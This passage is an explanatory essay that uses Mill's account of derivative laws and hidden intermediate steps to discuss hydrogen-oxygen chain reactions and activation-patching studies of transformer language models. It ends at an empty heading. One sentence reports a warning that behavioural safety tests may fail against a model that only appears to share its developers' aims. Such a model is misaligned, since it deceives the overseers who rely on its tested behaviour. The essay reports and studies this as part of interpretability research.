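# Explaining a complex system from its parts: intermediate links, the composition of causes, and wholes that are not sums

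## When a regularity can be derived from simpler laws

Explaining a complex system from its parts means deriving a regularity in the whole from the laws the parts obey, which parts are present, and how they are arranged. Chemists attempt this when they work out a compound's properties from those of its atoms, as do researchers who trace an artificial neural network's behaviour to particular pieces of the network. Such derivations succeed for some regularities and fail for others. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave an early and still useful account of the difference in a treatise on scientific reasoning, first published in 1843.

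One of Mill's examples in *A System of Logic* was the rule that rain tends to follow a fall in the barometer. He thought this rule followed from other laws and was not a basic fact about nature, although he could not supply the derivation. The barometer measures the pressure of the whole column of air and water vapour overhead. A fall must come from a change in one or both of them, so the rule about rain probably results from the laws of air and the laws of water vapour. He allowed that this guess could turn out wrong, but only if people came to know air and vapour well enough to show that their laws could not produce the rain.

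Mill calls a law *derivative* if it follows from simpler laws and *ultimate* if it does not. An *empirical law* is an observed regularity that people presume to follow from simpler laws, although nobody has yet derived it. It stops being an empirical law once someone derives it, even though the regularity itself has not changed. Early astronomers found by observation that eclipses return periodically, and this was an empirical law until the general laws of celestial motion accounted for it. Mill's examples of laws that were still empirical in his own day included the local patterns of the tides and the rule that an alloy is harder than the metals in it.

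Mill was not sure that anyone had yet found an ultimate law, though he thought that some must exist. He also doubted that everything would reduce to a single one. Even if someone discovered the motion or chemical change that comes before every experience of white, there would still have to be a law connecting that change with the experience, and that law could not be derived from laws about motion alone. So Mill concluded that there must be at least as many ultimate laws as there are distinguishable kinds of sensation.

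Deriving a regularity requires facts as well as laws. According to Kepler's laws, the planets move in ellipses. To derive the ellipse, one needs the law of the sun's attraction and the law that a moving body tends to continue in a straight line. One also needs to know that both causes act on the planets, and in what ratio. With a different ratio, the same two laws would give a different ellipse, or a circle, a parabola or a hyperbola. Mill used the term *collocation*, borrowed from the Scottish theologian Thomas Chalmers, for the facts about which causes are present, where, and in what proportions.

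Mill thought that collocations follow no law. He wrote that nobody could see any principle in how the different substances and powers are distributed through the universe. Order in the effects is no evidence against this, because causes that each act by a fixed law will produce some regular result from almost any arrangement. He gave the example of a kaleidoscope, in which bits of coloured glass fall at random and the mirrors still produce a symmetrical pattern.

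### Three ways of explaining a law

In the first volume of *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, Mill says that to explain a law is to name more general laws, together with collocations, from which it follows with no further assumption. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of explaining, which often means connecting something with what is familiar. The more general laws may be less familiar than the law they explain. Everyone has seen heavy things fall, but hardly anyone has an intuitive grasp of every particle of matter attracting every other. The general law also does not cause the particular one, which is a case of it, as the fall of a stone is a case of gravitation.

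The first way to explain a law is to resolve a joint effect into the effects of separate causes. The simplest case is what Mill called the *composition of causes*, where the joint effect of several causes equals the sum of their separate effects. If one force pushes a body north while another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been had the two forces acted one after the other. The sum can include negative terms. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the water level stays the same, though the stream and the drain have each had their full effect.

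Because effects can cancel in this way, Mill recommends in his chapter on the intermixture of effects that causal laws be stated as tendencies. The balloon seems to be an exception to "heavy bodies fall", but "heavy bodies tend to fall" has no exception, since gravity pulls on the balloon as it does on everything else. The air also resists a falling stone as well as the balloon. On this view, an apparent exception to a law results from a second law, which probably also operates in ordinary cases, where nobody notices it.

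Mill believed that causes usually compose, meaning that their combined effect is the sum of their separate effects. He called the laws of the exceptions *heteropathic* and found them mainly in chemistry and in living bodies.

The second way is to find an *intermediate link* between a cause and its effect. People had always known that touching an object causes a sensation. Then anatomists found that touch first causes a change in a nerve, which then causes the sensation, so one law became two. Sometimes the link is easy to see. Salt preserves meat by drawing out the water that rotting requires, and this water soon collects around the meat as brine.

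Each of the two new laws covers more cases than the old one. A soldier in battle can be wounded and feel nothing, so the nerve can respond without the sensation. People who have lost a limb feel pain that seems to be in it, so the sensation can arise without the touch. The old law fails whenever either step fails, and Mill concluded that it is twice as likely to be false as either of the new laws. This is roughly right on an assumption he left unstated, that each step fails independently with the same small probability *p*. The chain then fails with probability 2*p* − *p*², which is close to 2*p*. More usefully, someone who knows about the nerve can look for exceptions to "touch causes sensation" by studying what else acts on nerves.

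Third, several laws may turn out to be one. Astronomers calculated, from how the Moon's tendency towards the Earth varies with distance, that a Moon brought down to the Earth's surface without its sideways motion would fall as far in a second as any stone. Terrestrial gravity and the force that holds the Moon in its orbit therefore followed the same law. Mill called this kind of merger *subsumption*.

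Subsumption differs from the other two because it does not break anything down. An exception to the law of falling stones would also be an exception to gravitation, whereas an exception to "the planets move in ellipses" might only mean that the proportions of the causes had changed. Anyone who wants to explain a whole from its parts will mostly use the first two.

Mill gave two signs that a law is derivative, one for each of those two modes, that can be recognized before anyone has derived the law. The first is evidence of a step between cause and effect that nobody can yet observe, and his example was the formation of water from hydrogen and oxygen. The second is that the cause has many parts, so its effect is probably a combination of the parts' effects. His examples were gravitation, where the parts are alike, and the barometer, where they differ.

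Both signs yield only presumptions, and the second is weaker than it looks because it depends on Mill's premise that causes usually compose. Where that premise fails, a complicated cause may still be a good reason to think that simpler laws lie underneath, but not that adding up the parts will recover the whole. Mill supported the premise by arguing that science had already accounted for nearly all the known sequences with very complex causes, or had found signs of hidden links in them. He inferred that all such sequences are probably derivative and that ultimate laws are comparatively simple. This is an induction from past success, so how well it applies to a new complicated system depends on how much that system resembles the earlier ones.

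### Why an underived law is safe only where people have checked it

Mill argued that whether a regularity has been derived from simpler laws matters as soon as we want to apply it somewhere new. On Earth, geologists had found coal beds only above certain kinds of strata. Mill would not extend that rule to the Moon or another planet, even if there were coal there. The rule depends on the order in which materials settled on Earth, and other bodies may have started out differently.

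The argument applies to every empirical law. Because nobody has derived such a law from simpler ones, nobody knows whether it rests on laws alone or also on a collocation. If it does rest on a collocation, nobody knows what the collocation is or has a rule for guessing where else it occurs. A long run of successes shows that any collocation the law needs exists where people have looked, but it shows very little about other regions. Mill extended the limit from time and place to *circumstance*, holding that when a new factor enters, only a trial can show what it does to the regularity.

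Some empirical laws deserve more trust than others. The stages in an animal's life are probably successive results of a single developing cause, so their order depends little on outside arrangements. The order of rock strata has no such common origin, and Mill ranked it much lower. He also allowed empirical laws to be extended to neighbouring cases. Whatever sustains a regularity has lasted this long without visible disturbance, so it will probably last until tomorrow, but over twenty thousand years a slow cause could build up or a rare combination could occur.

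Knowing the causes of a regularity can widen or narrow these limits. Astronomers who know why day follows night can extend the rule to every body in the solar system except the sun, while people who had only observed the pattern could not have extended it beyond the orbits of the Earth and the Moon. Mill also imagined a bedridden man who has lived all his life within earshot of Niagara but has never seen it. The man might suppose that the sound will go on forever. If he knew that it came from water wearing away a barrier of rock, he would know that it must stop, and he could estimate when. A derivation can therefore lower confidence in a regularity by revealing a way it could end that observation alone would not show.

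A second difficulty is that one effect may have several possible causes, which Mill called the *plurality of causes*. Heat can come from the sun, friction, a blow, electricity or a chemical reaction. This undermines what Mill named the Method of Agreement, in which we collect cases of an effect and look for what they share. Suppose circumstances A, B and C come before an effect in one case, and A, D and E in another. A is the only common factor, but C may have produced the effect the first time and E the second, with A playing no part. Mill gave the example of two equally selfish people whose upbringings had only one thing in common, and it would be rash to blame their selfishness on it.

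The Method of Difference avoids the problem by comparing a case that contains A with a case that is identical except that A is missing. If the effect disappears along with A, then in that instance A was the cause or an indispensable part of it. This conclusion holds even if the effect has other causes on other occasions, but it does not rule them out. Sometimes further analysis finds a common element behind the different causes, as physicists of Mill's time were beginning to think was true of heat. Otherwise, the causes have to be treated as separate.

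Causes are harder to identify when many of them contribute to one effect at the same time. Mill's example was a doctor who wants to know whether mercury cures a certain disease. Many patients recover without mercury because other things also promote recovery, and many who take it fail to recover because they lack something else they need. Each cause has only a small share in the outcome, so none correlates closely with it. Good hospital records might show slightly more recoveries with mercury than without. Mill thought that a poor guide to practice and almost worthless as theory, which underestimates what statisticians later learned to do with randomised trials. But he was right that even a clear difference in recovery rates does not explain how the drug acts or in which patients it will fail.

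### The deductive method

Mill recommended what he called the *deductive method* for effects with many causes. The investigator finds the law of each separate cause, calculates what the causes will do together, and checks the result against observation.

The first step is experimental, and it works best when each cause acts alone or alongside causes the experimenter already understands. Nobody would have discovered the laws of motion by watching bodies that opposing forces held at rest. The difficulty of this step varies greatly between sciences. Mill was especially pessimistic about physiology, because separating the organs of a living body destroys the life the investigator set out to study. Disease offered a partial substitute for this separation, since it sometimes disturbs only one organ at first. But the disturbance soon spreads, and then it is hard to tell which change caused which.

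People who have completed the first step may still fail at the second. A gunner may know the force of the powder, the angle of the barrel, the density of the air and the strength of the wind, and still find it very hard to work out where the ball will land. Mill noted that mathematicians had found only an approximate general solution for three bodies that attract one another by gravity. So a regularity may follow from known laws and known collocations even though nobody can complete the derivation.

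Without the third step, Mill thought, the results of the other two were little more than guesses, since whoever does the calculation may have left out a cause. When a predicted effect fails to appear, he required the theorist to show, or at least plausibly suggest, what prevented it. He also required some of the cases used as checks to be as complex as the cases in which people intend to rely on the theory. The best check is to derive an empirical law that observers had already established independently, as Newton's theory yielded Kepler's laws. A mismatch can also help by revealing an omitted cause. When the calculated speed of sound differed from the measured speed, investigators traced the difference to the heat released when each sound wave compresses the air, which the calculation had left out.

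Mill's ideal was to know every agent in the universe at one moment, together with its position and its laws. He thought someone with this knowledge and more than human powers of calculation could predict everything that followed, apart from divine intervention. Nobody has ever known a living body or the weather this completely, but people can come surprisingly close with a trained neural network.

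### The parts of a transformer

The *transformer* is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Software first cuts the input text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and every later step is arithmetic. This arithmetic uses the network's *weights*, which are stored numbers that stay the same for every text. The intermediate results are called *activations*, and they depend on the text.

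For each token position, the network keeps a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as the model's main "information highway". The stream starts as the token's embedding, and each layer then adds something to it. Gaperon, a model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at every position.

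A layer contains two kinds of component. The first is *attention heads*, which work side by side and mainly move information between positions. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes how a head works. Each head has four tables of weights, called the query, key, value and output matrices. At each position, the head multiplies the stream by the first three to get three shorter lists of numbers, the position's query, key and value. It then compares the query from one position with the keys from that position and earlier ones, and each comparison produces a score. These scores determine how much each position's value contributes to a weighted average. The output matrix converts that average into a list of the right length to add to the stream. For instance, in a sentence that mentions a name twice, a head could carry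 information from the first mention to the second.

The second kind of component is the *MLP layer* (short for multi-layer perceptron), sometimes called a feed-forward network. It processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to each result (a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero), multiplies by another table, and adds the output to the stream. Without the non-linear function, the two multiplications could be replaced by a single one.

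*From Concepts to Components* (2025) puts the work of a whole layer in one line. Write r(*l*) for the stream after layer *l*, a(*l*,1) to a(*l*,*H*) for the outputs of that layer's *H* attention heads, and m(*l*) for the output of its MLP layer. Then:

r(*l*) = r(*l*−1) + a(*l*,1) + … + a(*l*,*H*) + m(*l*)

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the attention heads in each layer run before the MLP, so the MLP receives a stream that already includes their outputs. The layer also includes normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers to keep them in a workable range. The next layer starts from the new total.

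After the last layer, the network converts the stream into *logits*, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Each token has its own column of weights in a table called the unembedding matrix. To get a token's logit, the network multiplies each number in the stream by the corresponding number in that column and adds up the products. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Only the logits at the last position are used to predict the next token, because only that position has access to the whole text so far. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the network refines its prediction in the stream layer by layer, rather than producing it all at once at the end.

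*Training* sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. A training program runs the network on a passage of text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text, and developers usually add further rounds that reward answers they prefer. No one chooses an individual weight for a purpose. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

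In Mill's terms, the operations of the components are the laws and the weights are the collocation. Anyone with a copy of the network knows both completely. Unlike Mill's physiologist, they can also change one component and run the network on the same text, knowing that every other setting is unchanged. The calculation is routine too, because it consists of running the network.

Running the network, however, gives only one output for one text. A derivation would show why the outputs follow some pattern over a whole range of texts, including texts that nobody has tried, and researchers have few such derivations. Most of what developers know about a network's behaviour is empirical law, learned by giving it many questions and recording the answers. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that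 safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust against a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. A good test record is like the rule about coal beds. It shows that the right arrangement of weights and circumstances held for the texts in the test, but a new kind of text is a new circumstance, in which that arrangement may not hold. Plurality of causes also applies, because a network may reach the same correct answer to two questions by different internal routes, one of which fails on a third question.

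## Unobserved steps in chemistry: how hydrogen and oxygen make water

Mill used the formation of water as an example of a law with a hidden step. When someone mixes hydrogen and oxygen in the right proportions and heats or sparks the mixture, it explodes and leaves water. Mill had no doubt that this was a law of causation, and he argued that something nobody could see must happen between the gases and the water. Chemists have since found most of the steps that he could only infer.

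Chemists found hydrogen and oxygen in even the smallest drop of water they analysed, always two volumes of hydrogen to one of oxygen. So portions of the gases too small to perceive must have come together throughout the water. They must also have moved closer together than they were in the mixed gases, because water takes up far less space. Nobody could watch this happen, so nobody knew what laws it followed or how many stages it had. Mill thought there might be "innumerable intervening links" and was sure there were some.

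Neither premise would be enough alone. Every visible portion of a well-stirred mixture of the two gases also contains both elements, so the first premise does not distinguish water from the mixture. Most of the shrinkage in the second premise comes after the reaction, when steam condenses. At the same temperature and pressure, three volumes of the mixed gases become two volumes of steam. That is still a contraction, so Mill can still conclude that there is a hidden step, but not what the step is.

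### How often a chain of causes fails

If the gases are *a*, the water is *b* and the hidden step is *x*, then "*a* causes *b*" breaks down into "*a* causes *x*" and "*x* causes *b*". According to Mill's rule, such a chain is twice as likely to fail as either link. The rule works well for some chains and badly for others.

Suppose each link holds in 95% of cases and the two fail independently. Both hold in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases, so the chain fails in 9.75%. Doubling the 5% failure rate gives 10%, which is close. The estimate gets worse as the links become less reliable. If each link fails half the time, the chain fails 75% of the time, but doubling gives 100%.

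How often a chain fails also depends on whether its links fail independently. If two links each fail in 5% of cases, the chain fails in 5% of cases when a single disturbance always breaks both, and in 10% when they never fail together. Doubling one link's failure rate therefore gives the worst case for two equally reliable links. For unequal links, doubling is a poor estimate. If one link fails 1% of the time and the other 10%, and they fail independently, the chain fails 10.9% of the time, which is eleven times the first rate and barely more than the second. A long chain can fail often even when each link is reliable, since twenty independent links that each hold 95% of the time make a chain that fails in 64% of cases.

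These sums assume that *a* leads to *b* by only one route and that each step happens once. The second assumption is false for the formation of water, because the middle steps form a loop that can produce more of the intermediate substances than it uses up each time it repeats. A small change in how often one step occurs can then determine whether a mixture hardly reacts or explodes.

Mill's advice to look for exceptions by studying the middle step is sounder than his arithmetic. Chemists found the exceptions in this reaction at that step.

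### The steps Mill could not see

Until the 1920s, chemists generally assumed that hydrogen and oxygen molecules reacted directly. In his Nobel lecture, *Chemical kinetics in the past few decades*, Hinshelwood (1956) recalled that Victor Meyer had tried to study the reaction and apparently found it intractable. Max Bodenstein, a pioneer in measuring reaction rates, then showed that at certain temperatures the gases combine on the walls of the vessel. Hinshelwood's group at Oxford worked at higher temperatures, just below those at which the mixture ignites. They found that the rate depended on the size of the vessel and on the presence of gases that should have played no part, which did not fit a direct reaction.

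In Leningrad, Nikolai Semenov had just explained similar behaviour in phosphorus vapour. His explanation relied on *free radicals*, which are atoms or fragments of molecules with an unpaired electron. The most important here are single hydrogen atoms (H), single oxygen atoms (O) and hydroxyl (OH). Semenov (1956), in *Some problems relating to chain reactions and to the theory of combustion*, gave two reasons why radicals keep a reaction going. They react with molecules far more readily than molecules react with one another. And when a radical reacts with an ordinary molecule, at least one of the products must have an unpaired electron, which makes it a radical too.

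A few radicals have to appear before anything else can happen. LibreTexts' *Chain Branching Explosions* lists two ways: a hydrogen molecule may split into two atoms, or it may react with an oxygen molecule to give H and HO₂. After that, four steps do most of the work:

1. H + O₂ → OH + O
2. O + H₂ → OH + H
3. OH + H₂ → H₂O + H
4. H + O₂ + M → HO₂ + M

M stands for any other molecule nearby. It carries off energy that would otherwise make the new HO₂ fall apart at once.

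Only step 3 makes water. Suppose one hydrogen atom goes into step 1. Steps 1 and 2 together leave one hydrogen atom and two OH radicals, and each OH then goes through step 3, which gives a molecule of water and another hydrogen atom. The total is:

H + 3H₂ + O₂ → 3H + 2H₂O

One hydrogen atom has become three, which chemists call *chain branching*. *Near-limit H₂-O₂-N₂ combustion in nonpremixed counterflow mixing layers* (2024) gives the same sum and identifies step 1 as the slow step that sets the overall rate. Step 4 counteracts branching because the HO₂ it forms is much less reactive than the other radicals and usually lasts until it reaches the vessel wall, where it breaks down. A hydrogen atom that goes into step 4 therefore generally starts no more chains.

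The full mechanism has more than 50 elementary reactions, according to Tel Aviv University's *Explosion*, a laboratory guide for students, but these four and the loss of hydrogen atoms at the wall account for its main features. To show how much branching matters, the guide starts with one radical in a cubic centimetre containing 10¹⁹ molecules, and assumes that a radical collides 100 million times a second and reacts at every collision. The molecules take about 3,000 years to react if each reaction replaces the radical with one new radical, but less than a microsecond if each reaction replaces it with two. The guide leaves the case of 1.01 radicals per reaction as an exercise, and the answer is about 40 microseconds.

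### Why raising the pressure can stop an explosion

Whether hydrogen atoms multiply depends on how often they go through step 1 rather than step 4. [H] is the concentration of hydrogen atoms, and likewise for the other substances. Each step's rate is proportional to the concentration of each substance that goes into it, so the rate is k₁[H][O₂] for step 1 and k₄[H][O₂][M] for step 4, where k₁ and k₄ are constants at a given temperature.

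Oxygen atoms and OH radicals react almost as soon as they form. Step 2 therefore keeps pace with step 1, and step 3 runs twice as fast as either, because steps 1 and 2 each produce an OH. Every time step 1 happens, one hydrogen atom disappears and three soon replace it, for a net gain of two. Every time step 4 happens, one disappears for good. Leaving aside the walls and the trickle of new radicals that starts the chains, this gives:

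growth of [H] = 2k₁[H][O₂] − k₄[H][O₂][M] = (2k₁ − k₄[M]) × [H][O₂]

If the bracket is positive, the number of hydrogen atoms grows exponentially and the mixture explodes. If it is negative, the number settles at a low level, where losses balance the trickle of new radicals, and water forms slowly.

At a fixed temperature, [M] is proportional to the pressure. Raising the pressure increases k₄[M] but not 2k₁, so the bracket turns negative once [M] exceeds 2k₁/k₄. This threshold is the *second explosion limit*. A hydrogen atom in a denser gas meets more oxygen molecules, which speeds up steps 1 and 4 equally. But a third molecule is also more likely to be close enough to stabilise the HO₂, which favours step 4 alone. Any gas can serve as M, so adding an inert gas can also stop the explosion, which explains one of the Oxford group's odd results.

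The vessel's walls matter most at much lower pressures, where hydrogen atoms drift to the wall and disappear there before they meet enough oxygen. They reach the wall more slowly as the pressure rises, and the rate is also inversely proportional to the square of the vessel's width, so below the *first explosion limit* a higher pressure or a wider vessel can start an explosion. Above a third limit, at high pressure, the mixture explodes again. By then HO₂ often reacts in the gas before it can reach the wall, so it no longer reliably ends a chain, and heat also builds up. Slowly compressing the mixture at a suitable temperature therefore takes it from a slow reaction to an explosive one, back to a slow one, and then to an explosive one again.

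According to Tel Aviv University, this happens between about 400 and 600 °C. Below that range the gases react mostly on surfaces, and above it they nearly always explode. Yu and Glarborg (2026), in *Effect of HBr on Explosion Limits of Stoichiometric Hydrogen-oxygen Mixture*, list rate constants for both steps and allow for oxygen being only about a third as effective as hydrogen in the role of M. With their numbers, the formula puts the second limit for a two-to-one mixture at about 16 Torr at 450 °C, 39 Torr at 500 °C and 85 Torr at 550 °C. (Atmospheric pressure is 760 Torr.) The limit rises steeply with temperature because heating speeds up step 1, which requires energy, and slightly slows step 4.

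Yu and Glarborg's own simulation is much fuller and includes diffusion, heat flow and reactions at the wall. The limits it predicted closely matched earlier experimenters' measurements in a cylinder 1.8 cm across, for the first limit, and in a sphere 7.4 cm across, for the other two. The match is not entirely independent evidence, because the simulation needs a value for how readily the wall destroys radicals, and Yu and Glarborg used one that had already given reasonable predictions of these limits.

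"Hydrogen and oxygen explode when heated" is thus a derivative law. It follows from the laws of the separate steps together with a collocation, which includes the pressure, the size and surface of the vessel, and any other gases present. Someone who knew only the overall rule would have no reason to expect it to fail at a higher pressure.

Someone who knows the steps can find other exceptions by asking what else removes hydrogen atoms, as Mill's advice suggests. Hydrogen bromide does, through HBr + H → H₂ + Br. The bromine atom does little to continue the chain, so this step in effect ends it. In Yu and Glarborg's simulations, hydrogen bromide made explosion harder at all three limits, though the most important reactions differed between limits. They regard these results as qualitative, because experimenters have tested only traces of hydrogen bromide, measured in parts per million. Semenov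 described a simpler method, inserting fine metal wires that absorb the radicals, which works on branching chains in general.

### Finding the radicals

Semenov's colleagues directly observed two of the radicals, H and OH, in hydrogen and oxygen reacting close to the explosion limit, where the flame stays below about 700 to 800 °C. Under some conditions, the hydrogen atoms amounted to as much as a tenth of the starting hydrogen. All the radicals had disappeared by the end of the reaction.

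HO₂ took much longer to find. Chemists proposed it in the 1930s because they could not otherwise explain how the explosion limits shifted with temperature, pressure, vessel size and the mixture of gases. For about twenty years they had no firm evidence that it existed. In 1953 Samuel Foner and Richard Hudson, at the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, made hydrogen atoms in an electric discharge and mixed them quickly with oxygen. They then passed the products into a mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates molecules by mass. HO₂ has a mass of 33. There was always some signal at 33 because a little natural oxygen contains a heavier isotope, but the signal rose when they switched on the discharge and fell when they switched it off. Nothing similar happened at 34, the mass of hydrogen peroxide, so the extra signal could not have come from fragments of that molecule.

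The simple mechanism treats HO₂ as the end of a chain, but HO₂ sometimes reacts with a hydrogen atom to give two OH radicals, which continue it. *Second limit of hydrogen + oxygen mixtures* (1974) reports that this reaction alone did not fit measurements at 500 °C with very little oxygen. A precise fit required a second reaction, about a sixth as fast, in which H and HO₂ turn back into ordinary hydrogen and oxygen. Loss of hydrogen atoms at the wall might have caused the same discrepancy, but measurements of the first limit ruled that out. The formula 2k₁ − k₄[M] is therefore a good first approximation, but it would not have been enough to interpret these results.

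### One rate law, several mechanisms

The explosion limits were so strange that chemists had to look for hidden steps, but other reactions give no such hint. Hydrogen and iodine vapour combine to form hydrogen iodide, H₂ + I₂ → 2HI, and Bodenstein found in the 1890s that the rate is proportional to [H₂][I₂]. One would expect this rate law if a hydrogen molecule collided with an iodine molecule and they exchanged atoms. According to *The Rates of Chemical Reactions*, an online chemistry course from the University of Oxford, everyone assumed for nearly 75 years that the reaction happened this way.

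But the same overall law follows if iodine molecules are continually splitting into atoms and re-forming, and a hydrogen molecule reacts with two of the atoms. In equilibrium, [I]² equals K[I₂], where K is a constant at a given temperature, so the rate is k[H₂][I]² = kK[H₂][I₂]. The course adds a third possibility that gives the same law, in which a hydrogen molecule first joins one iodine atom to make H₂I, which then reacts with another atom. Measuring the rate at a fixed temperature in the dark, however accurately, cannot distinguish between these mechanisms.

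In 1967 J. H. Sullivan found a way to distinguish the two mechanisms. He shone a lamp on the mixture to split some of the iodine molecules, which broke the fixed relation between the concentrations of atoms and molecules. The rate followed the square of the concentration of atoms. The Oxford course treats this as the end of the simple-collision theory, but other chemists disputed that conclusion in 1974. The result may not rule out a reaction between hydrogen and iodine molecules that are vibrating so hard that they are about to split. If these molecules are in balance with the atoms, light that adds atoms will add such molecules too, and the rate of their reaction with hydrogen would also follow the square of the concentration of atoms. Sullivan's result is therefore strong evidence against a reaction with iodine molecules in general, but weaker evidence against one with these vibrating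 molecules.

Bromine looks as though it should behave like iodine, since the overall equation has the same form, H₂ + Br₂ → 2HBr. Yet in work of 1906–07 Bodenstein and Samuel Lind found a very different rate law:

rate = k[H₂]√[Br₂] / (1 + c[HBr]/[Br₂])

A collision between one hydrogen molecule and one bromine molecule would not produce a square root, and it would not explain why the reaction slows as hydrogen bromide accumulates. Around 1919 Jens Christiansen, Karl Herzfeld and Michael Polanyi independently proposed a chain that accounts for both. Bromine molecules split into atoms and re-form, and then:

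- Br + H₂ → HBr + H
- H + Br₂ → HBr + Br
- H + HBr → H₂ + Br

At equilibrium, the concentration of bromine atoms is proportional to the square root of [Br₂], which gives the numerator. Each hydrogen atom then reacts either with a bromine molecule, making more product, or with hydrogen bromide, destroying some. The balance between these two reactions depends on the ratio [HBr]/[Br₂], which gives the denominator. An odd rate law can therefore rule out more mechanisms than a simple one can, although some other mechanism might in principle produce it too.

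The last step in this chain is also how hydrogen bromide suppresses explosions of hydrogen and oxygen. The same step slows the formation of one compound and prevents the explosive formation of another, which illustrates Mill's point that the law of a single link covers more cases than the law of the chain.

A simple rate law, however, is no evidence that a reaction is simple. Semenov warned that chain reactions often follow simple laws and so look like direct ones. A reaction's mechanism also cannot be inferred from that of a similar compound. Two forms of propyl bromide differ only in where the bromine is attached, but one breaks down by a chain and the other splits directly into hydrogen bromide and propylene. In the second form, a chain reaction would produce a radical that cannot break down further, so the chain would stop.

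Interfering with the middle step helps, but the result can still be ambiguous. Nitric oxide removes radicals, so chemists used it to test whether a reaction runs by a chain. When they added it to butane that was breaking down under heat, the rate fell to a level above zero and stayed there. Hinshelwood thought the remaining reaction was a separate one that involved no radicals. Others thought nitric oxide was starting as many chains as it stopped. Hinshelwood pointed out that propylene and isobutene, which are very different from nitric oxide, lowered the rate to the same level. It would be a strange coincidence if all three started and stopped chains in the same ratio. But in some experiments with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, molecules went on exchanging atoms in about the same proportion to the main reaction whether or not nitric oxide was present, which suggested that radicals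 were still at work. Hinshelwood admitted that he might be wrong. Researchers who disable parts of a neural network face the same difficulty, since the behaviour that remains may come from a second route or from the interference itself.

The same problem can arise within a single step. H + O₂ → OH + O, the branching step in the formation of water, passes through a short-lived, high-energy HO₂. *What Rate Theories Compute* (2026) describes how Harding and colleagues calculated the reaction's rate using a statistical assumption about how this HO₂ breaks up. Their results seemed to fit one group of measured rates better if they raised the heat of formation of OH by about 2 kilojoules per mole. Ruscic and colleagues then measured and calculated that heat independently, and their results pointed to lowering it instead. With the forward rate held fixed, that correction reduced the inferred rate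 of the reverse reaction by about 23% at 1,000 kelvin. Troe and Ushakov replaced the statistical assumption with a model that followed the motion of the atoms. In their model, more of the high-energy HO₂ fell back into O and OH, which also lowered the reverse rate. Raising the heat of formation had improved the fit by compensating for a wrong assumption about how the atoms move.

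## Intermediate steps inside a language model

Chemists inferred HO₂ long before they could detect it, whereas researchers can read every number a language model computes between a question and its answer. Most of those numbers have no obvious meaning, though, and even one that rises whenever a text mentions Texas might not influence the answer. To show that such a number is an intermediate link, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes as the proposed chain of steps implies.

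### Direct and indirect effects

A good language model completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If Oakland replaces Dallas, the model completes it with "Sacramento". The logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento" measures the model's preference between the two answers. If this score is 6 on the Dallas prompt and −4 on the Oakland prompt, changing the city has a *total effect* of 10.

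For any component of the network, the *indirect effect* is the part of the total effect that passes through it, and the *direct effect* is the part that goes around it. The direct effect is direct only relative to the chosen component, and may still pass through hundreds of others. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that a transformer always has a path around any component, because the residual stream carries earlier results past it to the later layers.

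Researchers separate the two effects with *activation patching*, which takes three runs:

1. Run the network on the Dallas prompt and note the score, 6.
2. Run it on the Oakland prompt, note the score, −4, and save the activation of the component under study.
3. Run it on the Dallas prompt again, but overwrite that component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers respond.

Suppose the third run gives a score of 1. Overwriting the component lowered the score from 6 to 1, so the indirect effect is 5. The rest of the way down, from 1 to −4, is the direct effect, also 5. In symbols, let Y be the score, *a* the Dallas prompt, *a*′ the Oakland prompt and M the component, so that Y(*a*, M(*a*′)) is the score in the third run. Then:

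- total effect = Y(*a*) − Y(*a*′)
- indirect effect = Y(*a*) − Y(*a*, M(*a*′))
- direct effect = Y(*a*, M(*a*′)) − Y(*a*′)

The experiment can also be run in reverse, by inserting the Dallas activation into the Oakland run. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, explain that overwriting a good activation tests whether the component is necessary, while restoring one tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. If either of two components can do the job alone, overwriting one changes nothing, but restoring one in the Oakland run may be enough to bring back "Austin".

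### What to insert in place of the original

The conclusions a patching experiment can support depend heavily on the replacement. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked out twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, as it answered two-option questions about capital cities. A *neuron* here is one of the numbers that an MLP layer computes between its two multiplications. Setting all twelve to zero, a form of *ablation*, cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Zeroing twelve random neurons made almost no difference.

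The twelve neurons do not carry the answer, despite the apparent evidence that they do. An intermediate link has to vary with its cause, but these neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so replacing their values with values from other capital questions made almost no difference. They were a standing condition, like the vessel in which hydrogen and oxygen react.

Yavuz then tried two-step questions on three other small models. One question referred to the main character of *The Lion King* without naming him, and the right answer was Scar. Yavuz ran each model on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", saved the activations of twelve neurons at the last position, and copied them into a run on the two-step question. Qwen3-1.7B then answered "Simba". Across the three models, the patched answer began with the intermediate answer in 26 of 32 cases. For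 example, the answer to a question that started from the Eiffel Tower changed from "Paris" to "France". Patching twelve random neurons in the same way never reversed a model's preference.

This still does not show that the models pass through Simba on the way to Scar. "Simba" was the final answer to the simpler question, so the copied neuron activations may only have made the models more likely to output that name. Part of the effect was also disruption, since activations from an unrelated two-step question weakened the right answer considerably. A better experiment would replace one middle step with another and test for a predicted new answer that the inserted activations do not themselves encode.

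### From Dallas to Austin

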